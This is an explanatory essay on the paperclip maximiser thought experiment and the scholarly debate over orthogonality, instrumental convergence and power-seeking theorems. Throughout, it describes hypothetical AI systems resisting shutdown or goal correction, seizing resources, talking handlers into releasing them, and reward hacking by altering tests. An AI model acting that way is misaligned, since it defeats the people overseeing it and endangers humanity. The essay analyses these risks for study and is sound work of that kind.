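# The paperclip maximiser and the debate over coherent and incoherent AI as models of catastrophic risk

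## What is the paperclip maximiser, and where did it come from?

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined superintelligent machine whose only final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake, is to make as many paperclips as possible. It destroys humanity as a side effect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the scenario in 2003, and it has since become the standard illustration of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe without malice. Critics object that it is a poor illustration because real AI systems have many shifting motives and often fail erratically. Defenders reply that the danger never depended on a machine with a single goal.

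The dispute is about threat models, which are accounts of how AI could cause serious harm, including the cause, the steps and the outcome. In the paperclip case, the cause is misalignment, meaning that the AI has aims or dispositions its developers did not intend. The AI then gathers resources and defeats anyone who tries to stop it, and the outcome is human extinction.

### Bostrom's 2003 scenario

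*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect far superior to the ablest humans in nearly all fields, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. This excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which was clever in only one narrow domain. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community, which achieve things no individual could but which, in Bostrom's view, are not integrated enough to count as "intellects". The concept therefore included some degree of unity from the start.

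Paperclips appear twice in the paper. The first mention comes early, in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies, under the heading that artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom observed that humans are rarely willing slaves, but that a superintelligence might have service to humanity as its supergoal and feel no desire to revolt. It might equally have a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary", such as manufacturing as many paperclips as possible, and it "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". Bostrom did not explain how the machine came to want paperclips, because the example was meant only to make it plausible that a mind could be brilliant and still want something pointless.

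Bostrom described the paperclip maximiser while discussing how developers might fail to make a superintelligence philanthropic. They might deliberately build it to serve only themselves. Or "a well-meaning team of programmers" might make a big mistake in designing the goal system and produce a machine whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. Such a machine would turn the whole earth, and then "increasing portions of space", into paperclip factories. Bostrom also described a subtler failure, in which the machine creates a world that people today would judge desirable but that is actually a false utopia, with things essential to human flourishing irreversibly lost.

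Bostrom argues in the paper that a rational agent would keep its top goal. Suppose that goal is X, and the agent foresees that turning itself into an agent that wants Y would make X less likely. It judges the change by its current goal, so it will not rationally make it. Bostrom offered this as reassurance, since it implies that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would stay friendly, but the reasoning works for any top goal, including making paperclips. The argument that such a machine would be lethal needs a further premise about power, that the first superintelligence might have no rival and could kill other agents, persuade them or block their interference. Even a system confined to an isolated computer and able to communicate only by text might convince its handlers to release it.

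Bostrom's 2003 paper argued that goals would be stable only in a superintelligence with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, a condition that retellings usually omit. He did not argue that every intelligent agent must have a single top goal. Humans, he noted, have competing drives, desires and ideals that vary with their state, and "we might not even have one". He considered goal stability a good reason to give a superintelligence a clear top goal. Single-mindedness was thus a design he recommended for safety, and the paperclip machine is what results if the designers choose the wrong goal. Evidence that today's AI systems have no identifiable top goal does not refute the paper, because it did not predict that they would have one. The evidence does suggest that developers have ended up with systems that also fall outside the paper's reassurance that a superintelligence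 given a good top goal would keep it.

The scenario also has an exact form, which uses the idea of a utility function: a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that an agent can be described as maximising the expected number. According to Yudkowsky and other editors, in *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in the reference wiki of the online forum LessWrong, the machine's utility is linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If paperclip *i* exists for *t<sub>i</sub>* seconds, then

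U = t<sub>1</sub> + t<sub>2</sub> + t<sub>3</sub> + …

and the machine takes whichever action it expects to give the highest U. Two consequences follow from the sum. There is no point at which the machine has enough, because the millionth paperclip adds as much as the first. The machine is also indifferent to risk: offered a hundred paperclips for a year with certainty, or a one per cent chance of 20,000 paperclips for a year, it takes the gamble, which is worth 200 paperclip-years on average against 100. It need not be omniscient. The entry allows for a "bounded" maximiser, which considers only some of the actions open to it and always prefers, among those, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

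### The orthogonality thesis

The scenario relies on a claim that Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. In geometry, two directions are orthogonal if they are at right angles, so that one can move along either without moving along the other. On this view, making a machine more intelligent does not by itself bring its goals closer to anything a human would consider worthwhile.

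Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the other main figure in the history of the scenario, argued for the thesis in a podcast conversation with the writer Sam Harris. MIRI published the transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). In his example, a being from another dimension offers our civilisation a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it manufactures. People would work out how to make a great many, and the task would not make them stupid. They would still harvest food, since starving people make no paperclips, and they would do scientific research to find better methods. According to the thesis, a system that pursues paperclips for their own sake could be just as effective as a civilisation that pursues them for pay, with no defect in its reasoning and no special case in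 its design. It would only need to keep working out which course of action leads to the most paperclips, which is a question of fact, and then take that course.

The argument depends mostly on the step from a civilisation paid to make paperclips to a machine with no other goal. The example of the civilisation makes it hard to deny that any amount of intelligence can be put to making paperclips. But it does not show that a mind could lose all its other goals and stay competent, because the people in the story also have curiosity, loyalty and a wish to stay alive, which nobody had to pay for. Yudkowsky answers that a capable planner would adopt all of these as means to its goal. That seems right for things a planner can foresee needing, but it is less obvious for habits such as open-ended curiosity, whose usefulness becomes clear only afterwards.

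Others doubt the thesis on different grounds. Harris cited the physicist David Deutsch, who regards future AIs as something like our descendants, with values continuous with our own. Yudkowsky replied that what a given class of computational system does when switched on is an empirical question, which no definition of "intelligence" can settle. His reply also limits what the thesis can show, because the thesis concerns which minds are possible and leaves open which minds a particular method of building AI is likely to produce. Yudkowsky himself granted that making a human smarter may well change what that human values, and that agents whose goals shift as they grow more intelligent can certainly exist, but a paperclip maximiser is not such an agent.

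Few people dispute a modest reading of the claim. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky said that "intelligence can be directed toward any compact goal" and that AIs are not automatically nice. Caplan (2016) agreed with the second point and found the rest too full of jargon to judge. It is harder to explain why a machine with a harmless-sounding goal would threaten anyone. That explanation relies on a separate claim, called instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means.

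### Who thought of it first?

Bostrom's paper is the earliest full account in print, but the example may not have started with him. On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians mailing list, an email group for enthusiasts of radical technological change, about hostile AIs whose only admirable quality was a computational intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that summer.

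A gap of a few months proves little, because authors usually submit conference papers well in advance and Bostrom could have written his two passages before March. The March message mentions paperclips in passing, without presenting them as a new thought experiment, which would fit an idea already in circulation. The paper doesn't help either, because Bostrom credited nobody for the paperclips, though he cited Yudkowsky on two other matters, an experiment about whether a confined AI could talk its way out and a book-length proposal called *Creating Friendly AI*.

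The two men had by then been arguing on the same list for years, and the ideas behind the scenario predate the paperclip example. In December 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) defended the view that superintelligent beings would follow moral reasoning if it was objectively correct, and he quoted Bostrom's reply: "I am not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral." Another member of the list could not imagine a vastly advanced AI caring about something as prosaic as its supply of atoms. In the 1999 message *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Bostrom asked why not. He wrote that if the AI were even slightly better off with our atoms than without them, everyone could be dead, unless people had been wise enough to make sure that it was ethical. These messages suggest that Bostrom held both that intelligence does not guarantee morality and that an AI could kill people merely because it was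 indifferent to them, while Yudkowsky still resisted at least the first claim.

Yudkowsky is not certain that he came up with the thought experiment. When Harris asked whether it originated with Bostrom, Yudkowsky answered, "As far as I know, it's me," and then, "It could still be Bostrom." He had asked someone to search the archive of the mailing list where the idea plausibly began, and if it did begin there, he was the first to say "paperclips". According to a comment under *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a LessWrong timeline of early ideas about AI risk, the public Extropians archive runs from 1996 to 2003. But archives don't include private conversations, and the idea could have started in one.

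Searches of the old lists can also miss things. One AI-assisted search dated the earliest discussion of paperclips on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky had founded, to June 2004. But Yudkowsky (2004) had discussed "a mind that only wants paperclips" there on 15 February of that year, in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*. LessWrong's contributors have also changed their account of the idea's origin. The edit history of LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* shows that they credited Bostrom's 2003 paper in an early version, conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom "circa 2003" in a later one, and Yudkowsky's post to the Extropians list in a still later one. It is unsettled who had the idea first, though the earliest dated mention found so far is Yudkowsky's and the earliest published scenario is Bostrom's.

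### A wrong goal or an alien one

Who came up with the example first matters because, at least by Yudkowsky's later account, the two men drew different lessons from it. The difference anticipates a distinction on which much of today's research depends.

Developers of modern AI usually train a system rather than write a goal into it. They choose an objective, score the system's behaviour against it, and adjust the system to raise its scores. They may train for the wrong objective, which is called outer misalignment, or train for the right one but get a system that pursues another, which is called inner misalignment. Inner misalignment could occur if, for example, they reward a game-playing program for reaching a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level. The program may learn to run to the right rather than to seek the coin, and it will score perfectly until someone moves the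 coin.

Reward hacking is a related failure that is more familiar in practice. It occurs when a system scores well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. For example, a coding model rewarded when a program passes its tests may learn to alter the tests.

Bostrom's programmers, who make a mistake in designing the goal system, only loosely fit the description of outer misalignment, because they specify the goal directly, without any training. Yudkowsky described his own version in the conversation that MIRI published. Somebody had asked what right humans had to constrain beings smarter than themselves, since whatever those beings created would surely be worthwhile. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence might instead end up with "a randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum was a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. In this version, nobody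 wants or asks for paperclips. The developers try to give the machine a sensible goal, but making it take hold is technically difficult, and they get a random one instead. The paperclip stands for anything that has no value even to an observer with the broadest sympathies.

Yudkowsky called the familiar story, in which the AI running a paperclip factory takes over the universe, a distortion of this for two reasons. He argued that the first general AI will come from a laboratory that set out to build one, just as the first aeroplane was built deliberately. He also argued that the people in that laboratory will not be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips.

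The early record supports this account only weakly, though it does not contradict it. The March 2003 message does not include an explanation of how the AI acquires its aim. In the 2004 exchange, a correspondent, Keith Henson, suggested that a machine that thought about what paperclips are for might switch to plastic, then to report covers, then to magnetic media. Yudkowsky asked in reply what any of that would matter to such a mind, so long as there were paperclips, and added that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process". That sounds more like a warning to designers about what they specify than a worry about training going wrong. The inner alignment reading therefore rests mainly on Yudkowsky's later testimony, and the wiki's editors seem to have reached the same judgement. They first wrote that inner alignment failure was "the originally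 intended lesson", then changed this to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" that it was.

Between September 2020 and April 2023, the same editors renamed the LessWrong entry from "Paperclip maximizer" to *Squiggle Maximizer*. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* explains that many people had taken the story to be about an AI instructed to manufacture paperclips. The new name avoids that reading because a squiggle is a molecular shape that nobody would ask an AI to make. The new name has not caught on much outside the forum, and the entry itself mixes the two scenarios, describing a machine that collects molecular squiggles in one sentence and counts paperclips a few lines later.

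The difference between the versions matters in practice. If the problem is the objective, developers can hope to fix it by choosing objectives more carefully. If the problem is what training produces, even a flawless objective offers no protection. The common objection that nobody would be silly enough to ask a superintelligence for paperclips has some force against the factory story but none against the squiggle version. It also doesn't apply to Bostrom's paper, in which well-meaning programmers end up with the wrong goal system and nobody asks for paperclips.

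### From *Superintelligence* to *Universal Paperclips*

The scenario reached a wide public through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In an interview that Oxford University Press published in September of that year, Bostrom said that most final goals an artificial agent might have would lead to the destruction of humanity if the agent were capable enough to achieve them fully. His example was a superintelligence that wanted to maximise the number of paperclips, and might want to eliminate humans so that nobody could switch it off. He also said that the danger lies in the mind rather than in robots, because a superintelligence with no body could manipulate people into acting for it.

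In 2003 Bostrom used paperclips to illustrate a possible mistake, but by 2014 he was using them to illustrate the normal result of giving a powerful agent almost any goal. His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, also extended the example to goals that look self-limiting. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarises the book's argument that an agent that wants exactly ten paperclips, and has apparently made them, still gains more by becoming surer of the count than by stopping. It may therefore keep turning resources into ways to check. The book's companion example is a machine that tries to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, and takes over the world's matter to do so.

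Journalists simplified the story and changed where the mistake lies. In *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014), someone programs a machine to get as many paperclips as possible. It collects them, sees that it could get more if it were smarter, improves itself, and goes on to buy, steal and finally manufacture them on a planetary scale. Chen reported that Bostrom was worried about an agent that "lacks common sense". *A game about AI making paperclips is the most addictive you'll play* (2017) opened by asking what would happen "if we asked a super-intelligent AI to make paperclips", and suggested that a machine with common sense might ask how many were needed.

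That framing turns the example into a story about taking orders too literally, and it gets the machine's psychology wrong. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as exceeding humans in general wisdom and social skill, so it would understand what people had meant but have no reason to care.

The game was *Universal Paperclips*, by the designer Frank Lantz, in which the player takes the part of the AI. A blog notice, also called *Universal Paperclips*, described clicking a button to make money, spending the money on upgrades, and getting more money per click. The game reproduces the logic of the thought experiment, because a person with no interest in paperclips spends hours pursuing them efficiently, as the citizens in Yudkowsky's bribery example would. It also firmly established the factory version. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 profile of Bostrom, credits him with imagining a powerful system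 whose task is to improve the output of a paperclip factory, though the 2003 paper contains no such task. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun presents the scenario as a famous thought experiment about "poorly specified" AI.

By 2026, researchers who study how AI models go wrong were also using the paperclip maximiser to illustrate one extreme, a system that fails in the same direction every time because it is pursuing a goal. They contrast it with the opposite extreme, a system whose failures have no consistent direction. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, has proposed the hot mess theory, the hypothesis that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. If the hypothesis is right, the paperclip maximiser is a poor guide to what capable machines will be like.

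### Four meanings of "coherence"

Much of the debate over coherent and incoherent AI goes wrong because participants mean different things by coherence. Decision theorists mean that an agent's choices are consistent with one another. In the popular picture, coherence means pursuing a single goal. Engineers who build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, mean that an agent stays on task. Researchers who measure error mean that a model makes the same mistake each time.

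| Meaning | What it requires | A system that has it and lacks another |
|---|---|---|
| Preference consistency | Choices satisfy axioms such as transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | A shopper who always trades off price, taste and health at the same rates has consistent preferences but no single goal |
| Single-goal pursuit | All of the system's behaviour serves one fixed aim | A forgetful paperclip collector does everything for the sake of paperclips but keeps losing its stock, so it lacks long-horizon coherence |
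| Long-horizon coherence | The system stays on a task over many steps without losing track or working against itself | A coding agent that works for a day on whatever its user assigns stays on task but has no single goal across assignments |
| Low error-incoherence | Little of a model's total error comes from variation between repeated attempts, on a scale from 0 to 1 | A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high scores 0, the most coherent value, and pursues no goal |

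Unlike the other three, error-incoherence is higher when a system is less coherent. It is also the only one of the four that does not concern aims, as the thermometer example shows.

The paperclip maximiser is coherent in all of these senses. Its utility function makes its preferences consistent, everything it does serves one aim, and its plans extend over the lifetime of the universe. If asked to do anything else, it would fail on every attempt, in a way that served paperclips. The 2004 exchange on SL4 was partly about whether copies of one AI, separated by millions of light years, would come into conflict. A message quoted there argued that copies which all wanted paperclips would not, because "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated". Real systems can be coherent in some of these senses but not others. For example, a model whose answers vary between attempts may still finish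 a day's work, and an agent that stays on task throughout a job may have no goal that lasts beyond it.

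## Why would a machine that wants paperclips threaten people?

A workshop machine that bends wire all day serves a single aim and threatens nobody, so the paperclip maximiser must owe its danger to something besides single-mindedness. Bostrom never set the argument out step by step, as the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence*, but it comes down to five premises:

1. The machine is far better than people at predicting what its actions will lead to and at carrying out its plans.
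2. Its final goal gives no weight to human welfare.
3. The goal has no natural stopping point, so extra resources always let the machine achieve it more fully or more surely.
4. Staying in operation, keeping its goal, improving itself and gathering resources all serve that goal, and the machine will pursue them for that reason.
5. Nobody else is strong enough to stop the machine or to make cooperation its better option.

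If all five hold, the machine takes the matter and energy that people need to live, and it removes anyone who might interfere.

Carlsmith (2021) gives a better-known version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It has six premises, which Thorstad (2026) restates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The first two are that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. The third is that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The last three are that some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, that the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith tries to explain how a dangerous machine would come to exist, which the paperclip story takes for granted.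 Both versions depend on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal.

### What each premise contributes

A paperclip maximiser's best plan depends on how capable it is. A weak one has the same goal as a superintelligent one, but its owners would unplug it if it stole wire, so its best plan may be to follow instructions. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes a machine that wants only to calculate digits of pi and behaves well for as long as that yields the most digits. Once it expects more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". A weak machine's good conduct is therefore poor evidence of what it would do with more power.

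Premise 2, that the goal gives no weight to human welfare, is stronger than the argument needs. Thorstad points out that an agent could care about people and still be catastrophic if it treats their loss of power as much less bad than it is, or if it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs everything they stand to lose. A machine that values human survival at a trillion paperclips will sacrifice humanity if it finds a way to make two trillion by doing so. Small errors in an agent's values need not lead to catastrophe. Thorstad's example is a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. A machine that gives human welfare its proper weight may still want power, but as a means of helping people.

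Giving the machine a modest target seems an easy way to avoid the third premise, about stopping points. Bostrom replies that such a machine would never stop checking its count of paperclips, but this holds only if the machine gives up nothing it cares about by checking. Suppose it starts with a one-in-ten doubt about its count, each check cuts the remaining doubt to a tenth, and it gives up a millionth of the value of success with each check. The fifth check is worth nine millionths of that value, so the machine makes it. The sixth is worth only nine ten-millionths, so the machine stops. Some goals themselves give a machine a reason to avoid extra steps. Gallow imagines a machine that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and seizing resources would delay the delivery.

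Gathering resources may become easier, though. Bostrom supposed that a machine able to build one self-reproducing space probe could gather the resources of distant galaxies by launching it. Even if the machine cared only about events on its home planet, it could use those resources for better computers and stronger defences. Discounting the future would not remove this incentive. An agent that does so places little value today on resources it will obtain in a hundred million years, but it discounts the resources needed to launch probes at that time by the same factor. This reasoning does not apply to the milk robot, because its task is over before any such expansion could help.

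Without premise 4, on the means that serve almost any goal, the machine would not mind if developers switched it off and corrected its goal, even if it wanted unlimited paperclips. Premise 5, on the lack of resistance, explains why the story ends in extinction rather than a costly crime. Bostrom was thinking of what he calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rival, which can settle global policy alone. He conceded that competition among agents of similar power weakens the case for gathering resources, and that a latecomer may find others already hold everything within reach. A machine far more capable than people could still have rivals among other machines.

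### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's reasons

The list of convergent means goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", which he defined as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, he predicted that a chess-playing robot would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, unless its designers took great care.

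Omohundro's reasoning starts from the chess robot's ability to change itself. A faster search algorithm would help it in every future game, so self-improvement is among the most valuable things it can do. A change that accidentally altered its goal would spoil every future game, so the robot has reason to work out exactly what its goal is before changing anything. It can't play chess when it is off, so it protects itself. Space, time, energy and matter help with nearly any task, and nothing in a chess goal gives the robot a reason to avoid hurting people to get them. Omohundro also argued that such a system would turn itself into a maximiser of expected utility, which is a separate and disputed claim.

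He expected simple prohibitions to fail. If designers locked the robot out of its own code, it would treat the lock as an obstacle to winning at chess. If they gave it an aversion to modifying itself, it could build another machine to do the modified computations. The exact wording of the goal matters too. If the goal is a high number in the robot's internal register of games won, the robot can raise the number and stop playing. Doing so wouldn't help if the goal is to win actual games. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later restatement, lists ways of getting resources that others hold, from trade to manipulation, theft, domination and murder. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the point about survival more briefly in *Scientific American*. A robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, even though nobody gave it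 the goal of surviving.

Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. People wouldn't normally be said to have a drive to file tax returns, for example. They file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with most of what they want. Similarly, his instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them for that reason.

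Bostrom noted several exceptions. A program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy, so keeping its goal may matter more to it than survival. It might even change its goal, for example to make a binding promise to others who can inspect its code, or to free the storage used by a part of the goal that will almost never make a difference. An agent also has less need for intelligence of its own if it has reliable expert advisers. A sea squirt larva needs less of its brain once it has swum to a suitable rock and attached itself permanently, and it then digests part of it. With so many exceptions, it is hard to tell from the reasons alone how often they would determine what an agent does.

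### A theorem about shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to answer that question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), the final version of which appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They used Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Each process consists of a finite set of states, the actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward over time as possible.

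A small case shows how the argument works. An agent stands at a fork. One path leads to shutdown, which the agent can never leave. The other leads to a junction with three rooms, and the agent can enter whichever it likes and stay there for ever. It cares only about the reward where it ends up. Suppose that the four end states are equally likely to be the most rewarded. Shutdown is then the best of them with probability 1/4, so

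P(the optimal choice avoids shutdown) = 1 − 1/4 = 3/4

Counting gives the same answer. Any four different rewards, say 9, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and the optimal agent avoids shutdown in the other 18. With *n* rooms instead of three, the fraction of assignments in which it avoids shutdown is *n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches 1 as *n* grows. Turner and colleagues are referring to this kind of count when they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. Their example is a position in the video game Pac-Man where one direction leads to immediate death and the others leave thousands of outcomes within reach.

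They also gave a definition of power. The power of a state is the average, over possible reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from there, leaving out the reward for where it already is:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward in state *s*, V*(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from *s* onwards, and E is the average over reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

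Moving to a more powerful position is not always the better choice. Turner and colleagues constructed a case in which a large junction gives access to three end states and a small junction to only two of them. The large junction has more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but the small one is the better choice two times in three because the large one is a detour. So it is not true by definition that optimal agents seek power, and in some environments they tend not to.

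Trained systems may not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem concerns optimal policies in a finite world that the agent can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues note that in complex environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. In their example, an agent can go left, where there are two end states that are easy to find, or right, where there are three, two of which each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. An optimal agent has more options on the right, but an agent that is still learning is unlikely to find those two states, so in practice it has more options on the left.

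The theorem also counts every shuffling of the rewards equally, whereas developers try to choose a good reward function, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Training also does not necessarily give a system the reward function as its goal. The game-playing program was rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to run to the right. A trained system could therefore be more or less averse to shutdown than the count suggests. An agent can also avoid shutdown without overpowering anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

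### Useful to have, or worth seizing?

Power can be useful for most goals even if few agents will try to seize it. Bostrom goes from saying that something is useful to saying that agents will pursue it in a single sentence, and both Gallow and Thorstad object to this. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway. Thorstad could use the money in a bank, but he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, so he would not rob one even if he could get away with it. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) had earlier listed the messiness of human motivation among four possible weaknesses of the theory.

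Thorstad adds that an agent may pursue power only to a moderate degree. Most people want a salary, few rob banks for more money, and very few seek permanent control over humanity. An argument for catastrophe works only if agents would seek that kind of control.

A defender can reply that these examples depend on human limitations and scruples. Getting rich is hard work for Gallow, and Thorstad cares about the people he would rob, but a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would find the work easy and would not care about the people. Gallow anticipated the point about effort. He argued that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says that drawbacks shrink as intelligence rises is assuming something about the agent's desires, and believers in the orthogonality thesis should be wary of such assumptions. This objection is strong against claims about agents with unknown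 goals but much weaker against the original story, which specifies the goal. The only drawback a paperclip maximiser would see in a plan is the paperclips it forgoes, and a better planner will usually forgo fewer.

Gallow then imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires nobody had specified. He drew them at random, without favouring any outcome over another. In a one-off choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, so she is no more likely to resist shutdown than to accept it. With three or more actions, she is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. An action with many possible outcomes averages the good with the bad, while one with a certain result is more often the best or the worst on offer. The bias is modest. In Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses among three actions with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

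He also found that she tends to preserve her desires and to prefer actions that give her more choices later. He found no bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources, and concluded that his results at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

This differs from the three-in-four result because the two models treat shutdown differently. In Turner and colleagues' model, shutdown is one state with one reward. In Gallow's model, the agent, Sia, can care about everything that happens after she is shut down, and about whether she is there to see it. The world can turn out in as many ways without her as with her, so random desires favour neither survival nor shutdown.

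In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defended part of the convergence thesis against Gallow and against Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He too gave his agent random goals, and he assumed that it maximises expected utility. He measured power by the range of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) open to the agent. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger range extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, because the extra lotteries let it do slightly better whatever its goals are.

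On this account, an agent will usually choose to survive, assuming that lying idle is equivalent to being dead. A living agent can choose to do nothing, so it can bring about whatever its death would have brought about, along with much else. The agent might not agree that the two are equivalent, however. The assumption suits goals about the outside world, such as the number of paperclips, better than goals about the agent's own condition.

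Gallow had warned that a convenient definition of power can make its usefulness trivial. Power that costs nothing is useful, but so are birthday candles that cost nothing, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to hoard candles. Tarsney answered that his result has consequences for behaviour, since an agent will run some risk to reach a position that is better in every direction. Suppose a machine's best plan has an expected utility of 0.6, more resources would raise that to 0.9, and a failed attempt to get them would leave it with 0. If *p* is the chance of failure, the machine makes the attempt whenever

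(1 − *p*) × 0.9 > 0.6

which means whenever *p* is below one third.

Real choices seldom offer such clean gains, because most of them open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proved that in many such cases no one can rank the agent's options by power or any other convergent goal, so someone who does not know its final goal cannot predict its choice from convergence alone. He argues that convergence is a better guide to the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, presumably because such a position includes nearly everything that the alternatives offer. If he is right, a lack of resistance makes the machine more likely to try to take power, as well as more likely to succeed.

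### Random goals and trained ones

Thorstad's most damaging objections are to counting possible goals. In one, he replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a closed region of harmless states where an agent might do nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland has ten end states, then ten of the thirteen end states in the small case are harmless, and by the same reasoning as before the optimal agent goes there ten times in thirteen. If the count predicts behaviour, developers could make AI safer by telling it about Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that the ten states are much alike and treat them as one, then counting states was not a good guide to its behaviour in the original case either.

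A defender of the theorem might say that the three rooms stand for real differences in how the world turns out, which would matter for many goals, whereas the differences between ten ways of counting sheep would be irrelevant to most goals. This is a sensible answer, but it relies on a view about which goals an AI is likely to have, and much of the theorem's appeal was that it seemed not to need one.

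Thorstad also denies that a well-behaved agent has its values by luck. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he does not think he could easily have ended up with those two preferences swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of possible preference orderings that favour a crime, but it does not make any of them likelier. Similarly, he argues, a capable system that learns from good though imperfect training data does not acquire its values at random. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested giving every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds.

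The exchange with GPT-4o is weak evidence, because Bostrom's superintelligence would also know what people find abhorrent, and a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not predict how it would act with real power. Thorstad's stronger argument is that the published examples of AI systems pursuing the wrong goal fall far short of a wish to disempower humanity, and that many of them involve very simple systems. One agent, for example, learned to collect keys when it should have opened chests.

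Tarsney has the best reply to this criticism. He accepts that training might reliably remove an unwanted tendency to seek power, and he is unsure how hard that will be. But he argues that if power is useful for most goals, and intelligence does not guarantee good ones, developers should not be extremely confident that they have removed the tendency before they deploy a new agent. Their confidence should depend on how they trained the system and how it behaves, since they cannot infer its goal from a count of possible goals.

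## Must a highly capable agent act as if it maximised one thing?

Tarsney's results cover agents that maximise expected utility, and a paperclip maximiser is such an agent by definition. It is a separate question whether a capable machine would behave like one if nobody had designed it to. Omohundro thought that it would, and Yudkowsky defended the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). They reason that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will, in some situations, throw away things it wants. A competent agent would not do that, so it would choose as if it were maximising expected utility. If the argument is sound, people can know this about a superintelligence before anyone has built it.

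The "one thing" such an agent maximises is only a score, which may combine any number of things the agent cares about. Yudkowsky says explicitly that he has not proved there is a separate substance called utility that people should pursue instead of what they already want.

### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one coin to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 coins. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and a coin, then B for C and a coin, and finally A for B and a coin. The agent accepts all three offers and has A again, but only 97 coins. After 33 rounds it has A and one coin. Philosophers call this a money pump.

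Preferences like these need not be absurd. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic will give up $500 to move up one rank, and so prefers A to B and B to C. But $1,000 is too much to give up, even for two ranks, so the academic prefers C to A. A dean who knows this charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the academic has the original contract again and has paid the dean $60.

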